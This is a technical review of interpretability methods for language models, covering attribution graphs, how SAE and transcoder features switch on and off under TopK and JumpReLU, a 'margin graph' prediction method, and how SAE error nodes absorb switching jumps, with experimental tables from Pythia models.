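A surrogate gradient replaces the derivative of the selection rule. Attribution graphs leave that derivative out by attributing a feature's pre-activation, which changes continuously, instead of its activation. However, they include only the features that are active on the prompt, and an intervention can switch on others, as it usually does in small models with TopK SAEs. Applying the selection rule again to the predicted pre-activations removes most of the resulting error, but rerunning part of the model is often faster.

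### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to explain why a model produces a particular token after a given prompt. The features in these graphs come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. JumpReLU determines which features are active.

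When transcoder features replace the MLPs, two sources of nonlinearity remain between one feature and the next. Attention patterns set how much each token position draws on earlier positions, and normalisation rescales the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at their values on the prompt. They also add the transcoders' errors as constants, so the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

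Each feature's pre-activation is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If an earlier feature s has activation a_s, its edge to a later feature t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where w_(s→t) is the derivative of t's pre-activation with respect to a_s. Token embeddings and errors also have edges to later features, and the graph ends at the model's output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for building these graphs, point out that freezing the nonlinear parts makes each direct effect exact. One backward pass from a feature's input gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on it.

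In the running example with u = 2, the edge from u to f has a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The other 0.8 of f's pre-activation of 1.4 comes from elsewhere. This calculation doesn't use the derivative of the selection rule. The edge correctly describes u's effect on the pre-activation, but not on the activation. If u falls to 0, the pre-activation falls by 0.6, while the activation falls by 1.4, to 0.

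If u is 0 on the prompt, f is inactive, so the graph does not contain it. An edge score in a feature circuit would be zero because σ′ is zero. In an attribution graph, the derivative w is still 0.3, but the graph omits it because f is not a node.

Leaving out inactive features makes the graphs manageable. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only 235 are active on a given token. Later work has kept this restriction. The documentation of *circuit-tracer* describes attribution as computing the effects of each "non-zero transcoder feature", and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds its graphs from active features, token embeddings and outputs.

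### Suppressed features

Ameisen and colleagues list among the main limitations of their method that its graphs leave out inactive features. Sometimes a model gives an answer because one feature has kept another from becoming active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features, which promote declining to answer. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it knows little about, one has to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, which the graph doesn't show.

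A graph of active features includes weak suppression of a feature but leaves out suppression strong enough to switch it off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.5 from the question. If a "familiar name" feature contributes −0.2, the pre-activation is 1.3, and the graph shows the "can't answer" feature with a negative edge leading into it. If the contribution is −0.9 instead, the pre-activation is 0.6, and both the "can't answer" feature and the edge disappear from the graph.

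A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at the features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This requires a good guess about what to compare. They also suggest searching without such a guess, by ablating features one at a time and collecting the inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active.

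Looking at many prompts at once does not solve the problem. Two features can have a large weight between them but never be active together, so researchers filter the weights by how often both features are active. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection between them.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in the graph and comparing the effect on each later feature with the influence that the graph assigned to the pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify strong connections between active features. However, they divided each effect by the later feature's original activation, which is impossible if that activation was zero, so the correlation doesn't cover features that an ablation switched on.

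### How often does the active set change?

Li measured what such a graph misses, using SAEs instead of transcoders. The study covers five public pairs of TopK SAEs, four for versions of Pythia-70M and one for Pythia-160M. Each pair has one SAE on the residual stream at one layer and another at the next layer. Li added a public pair of ReLU SAEs for comparison. Li also trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs from scratch, because no public release offered the same SAE trained from several random starting points.

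Li tested 512 token positions from the Pile, a large text collection, each from a different sequence of 2,048 tokens. At each position, Li multiplied the activation of every active feature in the earlier SAE by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, one feature at a time, and reran the model's next layer to get the exact effect on the later SAE. In the main pair, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the earlier SAE has 16 active features at each position, so there were 8,192 interventions for each of the three factors.

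The table gives the share of interventions that changed which features were active in the later SAE. The last column gives the average share of the squared change in activations that came from features switching on or off, counting only the cases in which zeroing a feature changed the active set.

| SAE pair | Feature set to zero | Feature halved | Feature reduced by a tenth | Squared change from switching |
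|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 65% | 22% | 77% |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 56% | 19% | 84% |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 71% | 24% | 75% |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 70% | 24% | 73% |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 69% | 25% | 80% |
| Li's own TopK SAEs | 92% | 76% | 30% | 79% |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 69% | 53% | 21% | 5% |

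("Deduped" means that the model's developers removed duplicate documents from its training text.)

Features switched almost as often in the ReLU pair as in the TopK pairs, but switching hardly mattered in the ReLU pair because ReLU activations do not jump. In the public TopK pairs, the activation of a typical switching feature changed 6 to 10 times as much as its pre-activation.

Switching is common because so many features sit just below the cutoff and therefore have small margins. For a JumpReLU feature, the margin is its pre-activation minus its threshold. For a TopK feature, it depends on the competition. Let c be the kth largest pre-activation and c′ the next largest. Then

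margin of an active feature = z − max(c′, 0)

margin of an inactive feature = z − max(c, 0)

A feature's margin is positive when the feature is active and negative when it is inactive. Each formula includes a zero because TopK never activates a feature with a negative pre-activation.

In the earlier example, k = 1 and the pre-activations are 1.4 for P, 1.3 for Q and 0.2 for R, so their margins are 0.1, −0.1 and −1.2. Lowering P by 0.2 is more than its margin allows, so P becomes inactive. Q's margin rises to +0.1, although its own pre-activation has not changed.

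In the public TopK pairs, the inactive feature closest to the cutoff had a typical margin of only −0.008 to −0.018, in the units of the residual stream. The cutoff was only 6–15% of the largest pre-activation at the same position. Most of these SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features active, so a small disturbance is often enough to change which features are active.

The cutoff also matters when researchers compare graphs from SAEs trained from different random seeds. Li rewrote the graph of one pair of SAEs in terms of the features of another pair trained from different seeds. The result reproduced 85% of the original graph, measured by squared edge weights, when it used all of the second pair's features, but only 47% when it used just the active ones. Most of the lost part was on features just below the cutoff.

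### Two predictions from the same derivatives

Li compares two ways of predicting the later SAE's activations. Both start with the derivative of each later feature's pre-activation with respect to the earlier feature. This derivative is e_d · J v_u from the edge score, without the factor σ′. Multiplying it by the change in the earlier feature gives Δz_j, the predicted change in the pre-activation of each later feature j.

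What Li calls the standard graph adds these changes only to features that are already active:

predicted activation of j = f_j + Δz_j if j was active before, otherwise 0

The margin graph adds them to all pre-activations, active or not, and then applies the selection rule σ again:

predicted activations = σ(z + Δz)

In the running example, u falls from 2 to 0, and the predicted change in the pre-activation is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. The standard graph keeps f active and predicts that its activation also changes by −0.6. The margin graph lowers the pre-activation from 1.4 to 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, so it sets the activation to 0. This gives a predicted change of −1.4, which is correct.

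| Change in u | True change in f | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| From 0 to 2 | +1.4 | 0 | +1.4 |

The margin graph handles both directions because the derivative of the pre-activation is 0.3 whether or not f is active. It needs no surrogate gradient or window width.

For TopK, the rule has to choose the active features from the full list of new pre-activations. In the example with P, Q and R, the predicted values are 1.2, 1.3 and 0.2, so the margin graph correctly makes Q active at 1.3. If it compared these values with the old cutoff of 1.4, no feature would be active. Li's version with the old cutoff did badly on the main pair and also on Li's own SAEs, where its median error was 0.558, compared with 0.017 for the margin graph and 0.786 for the standard graph.

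Keeping all features takes more storage. With 16 active features in the earlier SAE, the standard graph has 16 × 16 = 256 numbers at each position, while the margin graph has 16 × 32,768 = 524,288. A researcher can't read a graph that large, so it would serve as a table for calculating the effects of a chosen intervention.

### When is the prediction exact?

Li proves that the margin graph's prediction is exact whenever the part of the model between the two SAEs is linear along the intervention, meaning that the later activation moves in a straight line and at a constant rate as the earlier feature changes. The derivative then gives the exact change in the later activation. The encoder is linear until it applies the selection rule, so the predicted pre-activations are also exact, and applying the rule to them gives the correct feature activations. The proof assumes that no two pre-activations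 are tied, but it does not require the selection rule to be continuous.

The standard graph can have a large error even in this ideal case, because it predicts zero for every feature that switches on. If those features account for a third of the squared change, the error is at least the square root of one third, or 0.58. In the public TopK pairs, they accounted for 33–39% of the squared change on average.

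In an attribution graph built from transcoders, the condition holds for direct effects by design. With attention, normalisation and errors frozen, changing one feature changes the pre-activations of later features by exactly w times the change. Applying JumpReLU again would therefore give the frozen model's exact activations, provided the layers are updated in order so that each feature responds to all earlier ones.

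Ameisen and colleagues already have such a procedure, called iterative patching. It changes a feature and then recomputes the later features layer by layer, so features that were inactive on the prompt can switch on. According to Hanna and colleagues, their library does this by default when a user intervenes on a feature, and it returns the new activations. The user can therefore see which features an intervention switches on, even though the earlier graph leaves them out.

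A graph that is exact for the frozen model may still be inaccurate for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, with attention held fixed, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the squared change. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

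### Curvature near the threshold

Li's SAE pairs have a complete transformer layer between them. Because that layer is not linear, the predicted pre-activations are only approximate, and a small error can put a feature on the wrong side of the cutoff.

Suppose that the pre-activation in the running example were instead

z = 1.05 + 0.0875u²

At u = 2 the pre-activation is 1.4, as before, and the slope is 0.35. At u = 0 the pre-activation is 1.05, so the feature stays active and its activation changes by only −0.35. The slope predicts a pre-activation of 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 at u = 0, which is below the threshold, so the margin graph switches the feature off and predicts a change of −1.4. The standard graph predicts −0.7, which is closer. Choosing the active features again turns an error of 0.35 in the pre-activation into an error of 1.05 in the activation.

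Li's second theorem states when such a mistake is impossible. The bound on the error in a predicted pre-activation is proportional to the square of the intervention's size times how fast the derivative changes along the intervention. Under TopK, a feature's predicted state must be correct if its predicted margin is larger than its own error bound plus the largest error bound among the features on the other side of the cutoff.

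A JumpReLU threshold is fixed, so only the feature's own error counts. In the curved example, the possible error is 0.35 and the predicted margin is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The margin is smaller in magnitude than the error, so the theorem does not determine the feature's state, and the predicted state is wrong.

To apply the bound in practice, Li used three points along each intervention to estimate how fast the derivative changes, and set aside the largest interventions. This check accepted between 59% and 87% of the predictions about whether a feature would be active, and all 668 million accepted predictions were correct. But most features in an SAE are inactive and far from the cutoff, so they are easy to predict. Among the features predicted to be active, the check accepted only 32–57%. The derivative could also change faster between the three points than estimated, so passing the check is strong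 evidence that a prediction is correct, but not proof.

### How accurate is the margin graph?

Li measures error as the distance between the predicted and true changes in activations, divided by the size of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. The table gives the median over all interventions.

| SAE pair | Standard, set to zero | Standard, halved | Standard, reduced by a tenth | Margin, set to zero | Margin, halved | Margin, reduced by a tenth |
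|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.017 | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.612 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.018 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
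| Li's own TopK SAEs | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

When a feature is set to zero on the TopK pairs, the standard graph is only slightly better than predicting no change. The margin graph removes 84% of the error on the main pair and 96% on the Pythia-160M pair.

The table reports medians, which partly explains why the standard graph looks accurate when a feature falls by only a tenth. About four in five of these small interventions on the public pairs leave the active set unchanged, so the median describes a case without switching. When a feature is halved, more than half of the interventions change the active set, and the median error rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A small intervention that does cause a switch should still produce a large relative error, because the jump is about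 as large as in a bigger intervention while everything else changes less.

The most direct comparison between selection rules is between the ReLU and TopK pairs on Pythia-70M-deduped, which use the same model and layers. The standard graph's error is 0.075 for the ReLU pair and 0.794 for the TopK pair. The jumps may not explain all of this difference. The two pairs' SAEs come from different libraries and had different amounts of training. The earlier ReLU SAE also has about 87 active features per position instead of 16, so zeroing one of them may be a milder intervention. But only a small share of the change in the ReLU pair came from switching, which fits the explanation that jumps cause most of the standard graph's error.

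Li also tested whether better derivatives would help without a new selection. The softmax correction, which Kramár and colleagues had proposed for attribution patching, recomputes the attention pattern exactly and uses derivatives for the rest of the layer. On the main pair, with all three factors pooled, the median errors were:

| | Keep the old active set | Choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 0.564 | 0.033 |
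| Softmax correction | 0.552 | 0.024 |

Correcting for attention made almost no difference until Li also chose the active features again. The result was even clearer with integrated gradients, for which Li averaged the derivatives of the pre-activations at five points along the path. After Li chose the active features again, the median error on the main pair was 0.000028.

### Which features switch on?

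The margin graph also predicts which features will switch on or off. On the public TopK pairs, between 80% and 90% of the features it predicted would switch on did so, and it correctly predicted between 82% and 92% of the features that switched on. Its predictions were slightly better for features that switched off.

The margin and the predicted change together identify which features switch on much better than either does alone. Li tested this on the main pair by setting the number of features each method selected to the number that actually switched on. Selecting the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time. Selecting those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3% of the time, presumably because most of them started too far below the cutoff. Combining the two, as the margin graph does, was right 85% of the time.

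This is close to the search that Ameisen and colleagues had in mind for inactive features that one ablation would activate. For each active feature in the earlier SAE, one derivative calculation gives the predicted change in every later pre-activation, and the selection rule then picks the candidates. Nobody appears to have tried this on transcoder graphs. The search could miss the "can't answer" features if several familiar-name features suppress them at once, because removing one might not activate them. Many of the candidates it finds may be unimportant features that happen to lie just below the cutoff.

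### Ablating several features at once

The derivatives for single features can be added up to predict what happens when several change together. This works less well as the number grows, because the combined intervention is larger and the layer is less nearly linear over that distance. Li set random groups of features to zero at the same position:

| Features set to zero | Main pair, standard | Main pair, margin | Li's own SAEs, standard | Li's own SAEs, margin |
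|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.770 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.676 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.590 | 0.405 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.551 | 0.458 |

The margin graph's advantage shrinks quickly as more features are removed. With 16 removed, it does worse than the standard graph on the main pair, as in the curved example. This is an extreme intervention because that pair has 16 active features, and removing them all leaves only the SAE's constant vector and its error. On Li's own SAEs, which have 32 active features, the margin graph still does better than the standard graph.

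Averaging the derivatives along the path before choosing the active features again removes most of this error. With five points on the path, the error for 16 features is 0.124 on the main pair and 0.004 on Li's own SAEs. Li recommends this method for ablating many features together. It must recalculate the derivatives for each group of features, whereas the margin graph reuses those already calculated.

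### Is it worth the computation?

For the interventions in this study, rerunning the layer was usually faster than predicting the result. On an Nvidia A100, all 48 interventions at one position of the main pair took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.93 milliseconds with exact recomputation. The standard graph took 10.2 milliseconds, so nearly all of the margin graph's time went into computing derivatives rather than choosing the active features again.

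The time spent computing derivatives doesn't grow with the number of interventions, so the graph's speed compares better with recomputation as that number rises. On an Apple M4, a laptop chip, the margin graph was faster than recomputation at 192 or more interventions per position. On the A100, it was still slower at 768, the largest number Li tried. Li concludes that anyone who needs only the new activations should recompute them.

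On the A100, integrated gradients with five points and a new selection of active features took 10.7 milliseconds for the 48 interventions, barely longer than the margin graph, and was about a thousand times as accurate. On the Apple chip, it took more than twice as long as the margin graph.

These timings cover one position and one layer, where recomputation is especially fast. Following an effect through many layers of a large model would take longer, but so would computing derivatives through them, and Li did not time that case. If several features change together, the entries in a graph also show how much each one moved a later pre-activation, which a single rerun does not.

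### Would the results carry over to JumpReLU?

Li defines the margin for JumpReLU, but none of the pairs in the table uses JumpReLU, so the measured error rates apply only to TopK and ReLU. The margin graph should be simpler for JumpReLU, because each threshold is fixed and features do not compete to be active. How often features switch depends on how many are close to their thresholds, and that number could differ from the number crowded just below a TopK cutoff.

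The transcoders available for attribution graphs also differ in their selection rule. Of the sets that Hanna and colleagues list, only the one Google released for Gemma-2-2B uses JumpReLU, and the others use ReLU. Graphs built from the ReLU transcoders still leave out inactive features, but a feature that barely crosses zero adds little. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku also use JumpReLU, and the size of the omission in their graphs is unknown.

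Li's models are also very small, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The error rates above are all for the next layer at the same token position, although Li also followed some effects two layers downstream. The error measure weights all features equally, whether or not they matter for what the model does next. In Li's one test on the model's output, the margin graph's activations were more accurate than the standard graph's but gave worse predictions, because the test kept the later SAE's error fixed.

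## What do error nodes absorb?

When a feature switch makes the later SAE's reconstruction jump, the SAE's error jumps by the same amount in the opposite direction. Li kept this error fixed in the output test, which leaves out the error's jump. A calculation that includes the reconstruction's jump but keeps the old error gets the model's activation wrong.

### The opposite jump

The reconstruction and the error always add up to the model's activation, x, which changes continuously when an earlier feature changes. So if the reconstruction suddenly falls by 1, the error must rise by 1 at the same point.

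In the running example, x = 0.8 + 0.3u and the downstream feature f has a threshold of 1:

| u | Activation of the model, x | Feature, f | Error, x − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

At first the feature follows x and the error stays at 0. At the threshold, the feature drops by 1 and the error rises by 1. From then on the feature stays at 0 and the error follows x.

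Suppose a researcher now predicts x by updating the feature and keeping the old error of 0. The feature's correct new value is 0, which gives x = 0 instead of 0.8. The first-order prediction lowers the feature by only 0.6, to 0.8, which gives the correct x even though the feature should be 0.

The first-order prediction isn't always right. If u rises from 0 to 2, the true new value of x is 1.4, and the old error is 0.8. Adding that error to the correct feature activation of 1.4 gives x = 2.2, which is 0.8 too high. The first-order prediction leaves the feature at 0 and x at 0.8, which is 0.6 too low.

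The TopK example with k = 1 shows more clearly what goes wrong. Let the decoder directions p, q and r of the three features be perpendicular, with length 1, and let the activation be

x = 1.4p + 1.3q + 0.2r

Only P is active, so the reconstruction is 1.4p and the error is 1.3q + 0.2r. The intervention lowers P's part of x from 1.4 to 1.2, and Q replaces P as the active feature. The reconstruction becomes 1.3q and the error becomes 1.2p + 0.2r. The activation changes by 0.2, while the error changes by about 1.8.

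Adding the new reconstruction to the old error gives 2.6q + 0.2r. The old error already contained Q's contribution, so the sum counts Q twice and omits P. The first-order prediction keeps P active at 1.2 and gives 1.2p + 1.3q + 0.2r, which is exactly right.

### How large is it in real SAEs?

Li measured the opposite jump by splitting each change in the later layer's activation into three vectors: the contribution of features that stayed active, the contribution of features that switched, and the change in the error. Li calculated each contribution by multiplying each feature's change by its decoder direction and adding the results.

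When an intervention changed the active set, the switching features' contribution was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the activation on the public TopK pairs, and 1.56 times as large on Li's own SAEs. Most of this contribution pointed in directions in which the activation did not move. On the public pairs, its component along the actual change was 21–29% of that change, so the other parts of the change had to cancel most of the switching features' contribution.

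Counting all features, the contribution was 1.41 to 1.82 times as large as the activation's change, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.27 to 0.50. These figures allow a rough estimate of how far the error moves. With a ratio of 1.6 and a cosine of 0.4, the change in the error is

√(1 + 1.6² − 2 × 1.6 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5

times as large as the change in the activation. In the running example the corresponding ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

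Li also proves a lower bound on the contribution of two TopK features when one replaces the other. The bound is the cutoff times the distance between their decoder directions, minus three times the largest change in any pre-activation. A smaller intervention reduces only the subtracted term, so the jump remains as long as the features still switch. In one constructed case, the activation changed by 0.000015 and the error by 2.548. If the two features have the same decoder direction, however, the reconstruction barely changes when one replaces the other.

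A version of this lower limit that also covers several replacements at once held for all 345,178 interventions that changed the active set of a TopK SAE. The actual jumps were usually well above it. For single replacements on the public pairs where the limit was above zero, it was typically 1.21 times the change in the activation, while the measured contribution was 2.61 times that change.

In the ReLU pair, by contrast, switching features contributed only 0.045 times the activation's change, even though its SAEs leave more of the variance unexplained (17% and 22% at the two layers) than the public TopK SAEs do (6–17%). The size of an SAE's error on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much it jumps.

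The ReLU pair's error still changes a lot, but for a different reason. Across all interventions, the features typically accounted for only 38% of the activation's change along its own direction, leaving 62% to the error. Since switching contributes so little here, most of that 62% must be change that the SAE doesn't capture at all.

### Better activations, worse output

Li's output test used the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, with sentences of the form "The author near the cabinets". The model should choose a verb that agrees with "author", not "cabinets". The output measure was the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

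Li scaled each of the 16 active features in the earlier SAE by 0, 0.5 and 0.9 at the last token of each of 200 sentences, for a total of 9,600 interventions. Li kept the 4,893 that changed the output measure by at least 0.034, a threshold set beforehand using other sentences. For each one, Li inserted the predicted activations into the later layer, kept the original error, and ran the rest of the model. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and true changes in the output measure.

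| Activations inserted at the later layer | Error at the later layer | Mean error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | Old | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random inactive features | Old | 0.185 |
| No change | Old | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | Old | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | Old | 0.285 |

In the row for the exact activations, the prediction was worse than assuming that nothing changed, even though every feature's value was known perfectly. Inaccuracy in the margin graph therefore can't be the main problem. When Li combined the exact activations with the new error, the result matched the true change to within rounding.

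The results fit double counting, in which the original error nodes already contain the contributions of the added features. Adding only the features that the margin graph predicted would switch on raised the standard graph's error from 0.146 to 0.247. Adding the same number of random inactive features raised it only to 0.185.

Before running the test, Li required the margin graph's mean error to be less than 80% of the standard graph's. It was 195%, and the margin graph came closer to the truth in only 22% of the interventions. The result covers one task and one pair of SAEs. Li had planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of words, but dropped it because Pythia-70M mostly failed at it.

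This doesn't make the standard graph a better description of the features, because its mistakes about which features are active merely happen to suit an old error. The margin graph is the better choice for finding out which features respond. Predicting the output also requires the new error, which has to be calculated from the model's new activation. Once that activation is known, the rest of the model can run without any features.

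### Two layers in a row

The same problem arises when a researcher traces an effect through a chain of SAEs. Li changed features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted how an SAE at layer 5 would respond, varying the information passed through layer 4. In the table, predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| What the calculation passes on from layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Feature changes predicted by the standard graph | 0.884 |
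| Feature changes predicted by the margin graph | 0.999 |
| Exact feature changes | 0.996 |
| Change in the model's activation, predicted from derivatives | 0.053 |
| Exact change in the model's activation | 0.029 |

Passing on the exact feature changes was almost as bad as predicting nothing, because the change in the error never reached the second layer. The predictions worked only when the calculation used the model's own activation at layer 4 and an SAE's encoder again at layer 5. The pass-through gradient in Marks and colleagues' feature circuits is similar, since it carries the gradient past each SAE unchanged in the backward pass.

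Attribution graphs built from transcoders have a version of this problem. An MLP's output changes continuously with its input, so a jump in the transcoder's output requires an opposite jump in its error. When Ameisen and colleagues intervene in their replacement model, they keep that error fixed. Keeping it fixed probably accounts for part of the mismatch between their model and the original, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

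### What does an error contain?

On a single input, part of the error comes from concepts for which the SAE has a feature. A feature just below its threshold leaves its whole contribution in the error, as f does at u = 0, and an active feature's value may be too low for how strongly its concept is present. The rest of the error comes from concepts for which the SAE has no feature.

A switching jump is different because it exists only in a comparison between two runs. When f switches off, the remaining 0.8 along its direction moves from the feature to the error. The SAE has stopped representing the concept with a feature, even though the model has neither gained nor lost a concept.

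These parts are hard to tell apart by inspecting an error. A linear function of the activation can typically predict only about half of an SAE's error. One hypothesis is that the predictable half consists of features the SAE hasn't learned and that the SAE itself introduces the other half. Contributions lost below a threshold would belong mostly to the half the SAE introduces, because cutting off small values is not a linear operation.

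The variance an SAE misses also depends on what it has to reconstruct. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. An ordinary SAE left a squared error equal to 16.2% of the activations' mean squared length. An SAE trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation left 9.7%, but the averaging had already removed the detail of individual tokens. When they applied this second SAE to individual tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the activations' mean squared length. A small error therefore shows only that the features capture the signal the SAE was trained on.

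### What can a gradient score detect?

The gradient of m with respect to the error is the same as its gradient with respect to x. The node score of an error is therefore

∇_x m · (ε_patch − ε_clean)

When a researcher compares two inputs, the change in the error includes any switching jump, as does the change in a feature's activation. When u goes from 2 to 0 in the running example, the error's node score is 2 × 0.8 = +1.6 and the feature's is −2.8. They add up to −1.2, the true change in m.

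This score sums the effects of everything in the error, so a missing concept that raises m by 1.6 and another that lowers it by 1.5 would together score only 0.1. The error node might then fall below the threshold for inclusion in the circuit. A large score may also offset a feature that switched, rather than reflect a missing concept. In the running example, the error scores +1.6 although the SAE has a feature for the concept. One could check whether the change in the error lies along the decoder directions of the features that switched, but published circuits don't appear to separate this part from the rest of the error.

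If the intervention sets the error to zero instead, the score is −∇_x m · ε_clean. This score reflects what the SAE missed on the clean input, whether or not the SAE has a feature for it. It can't reflect a jump caused by a feature switching on or off, because it uses the error from only one input.

Edge scores omit the jump in both cases because they use the error's derivative. At u = 2 the feature follows x exactly, so the error's derivative with respect to u is 0. At u = 0 the feature is inactive and the error follows x, so the derivative is 0.3. The table compares edge scores with the effects of setting either node to its new value while holding the other at its old one.

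| Route from u to m | True effect, u from 2 to 0 | Edge score | True effect, u from 0 to 2 | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the feature | −2.8 | −1.2 | +2.8 | 0 |
| Through the error | +1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | +1.2 |
| Sum | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The sums are correct in both directions, but the split between the feature and the error is wrong. When u rises from 0 to 2, all the attribution goes to the error, and the error's score has the wrong sign. A circuit diagram would show u acting through the unexplained error, although u's effect is to switch on a known feature.

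As u goes from 2 to 0, averaging the gradient along the path gives −0.8 for the feature and −0.4 for the error, which also add up to −1.2. The averaged gradient leaves out −2.0 on one route and +2.0 on the other, and these omissions cancel. Checking that all scores add up to the total change therefore won't reveal a missed jump if the sum includes the error nodes.

### How much do circuits depend on error nodes?

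To find out how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, Marks and colleagues ran the model with only the circuit's nodes intact. They set every other node to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average output measure with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the measure for the full model, and m(∅) is the measure with every node set to its average. If m(C) is 2.5, m(M) is 3.0 and m(∅) is 0.5, faithfulness is 0.8.

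On four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of fewer than 100 features and errors explained most of the model's performance, while circuits of single neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to neurons because each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, so they repeated the test without some of the error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be. Removing the attention and MLP output errors did less damage.

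The amount of variance in the errors doesn't explain this difference, since the SAEs captured 85–96% of the variance in the residual stream, 83–92% in attention outputs and 85–99% in MLP outputs. But replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer raised the model's average loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. An increase of 0.5 means the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 40%. The residual stream is more sensitive because it carries everything that earlier layers have added, whereas an attention or MLP output is a single addition to it.

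SAE errors are necessary for much of the model's behaviour, but they can't produce it without the features. When Marks and colleagues disabled just a few nodes from their circuits, the model could no longer do the task, even with all the errors left in place.

Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, depends similarly on its residual-stream errors. Preliminary experiments tested this with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Setting the errors at the last token to their average values in all but the final two of the model's 26 layers cut faithfulness to 0.13. Most of the drop came from the middle layers, as averaging only the errors of layers 11 to 18 cut faithfulness to about 0.3.

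With the errors still disabled, restoring about 25 important features around layers 18 and 19 to their original values reversed much of the loss, bringing faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.9. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 made little difference. This suggests that the model uses information in the earlier errors to compute a small group of later features, which then determine the verb. The errors may also have other roles, since restoring one route can make up for damage to another.

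The errors must contain information about the sentence, because copying an error from a sentence whose subject differed in number increased the model's preference for the other verb form. Removing errors might also disrupt the model by creating activations that it never encounters on normal text, but that can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has established whether the information consists of concepts without a feature, intermediate steps spread over several layers, or weak contributions that fell below a threshold. The last is possible because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU.

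The same experiments also showed that the faithfulness score is unreliable when the full model's output barely favors the correct verb, because the denominator is then close to zero and the score can take extreme values. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83 on all sentences but only 0.53 on those where the model's output clearly favored the correct verb. The circuit worked well on about half of these clearer sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

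### Completeness and replacement scores

A researcher can estimate how much an attribution graph depends on errors without disabling anything. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, both based on the absolute sizes of the edges. Every path traced back from the output ends at a prompt token or an error, and the replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that comes from tokens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output strongly.

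Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.76.

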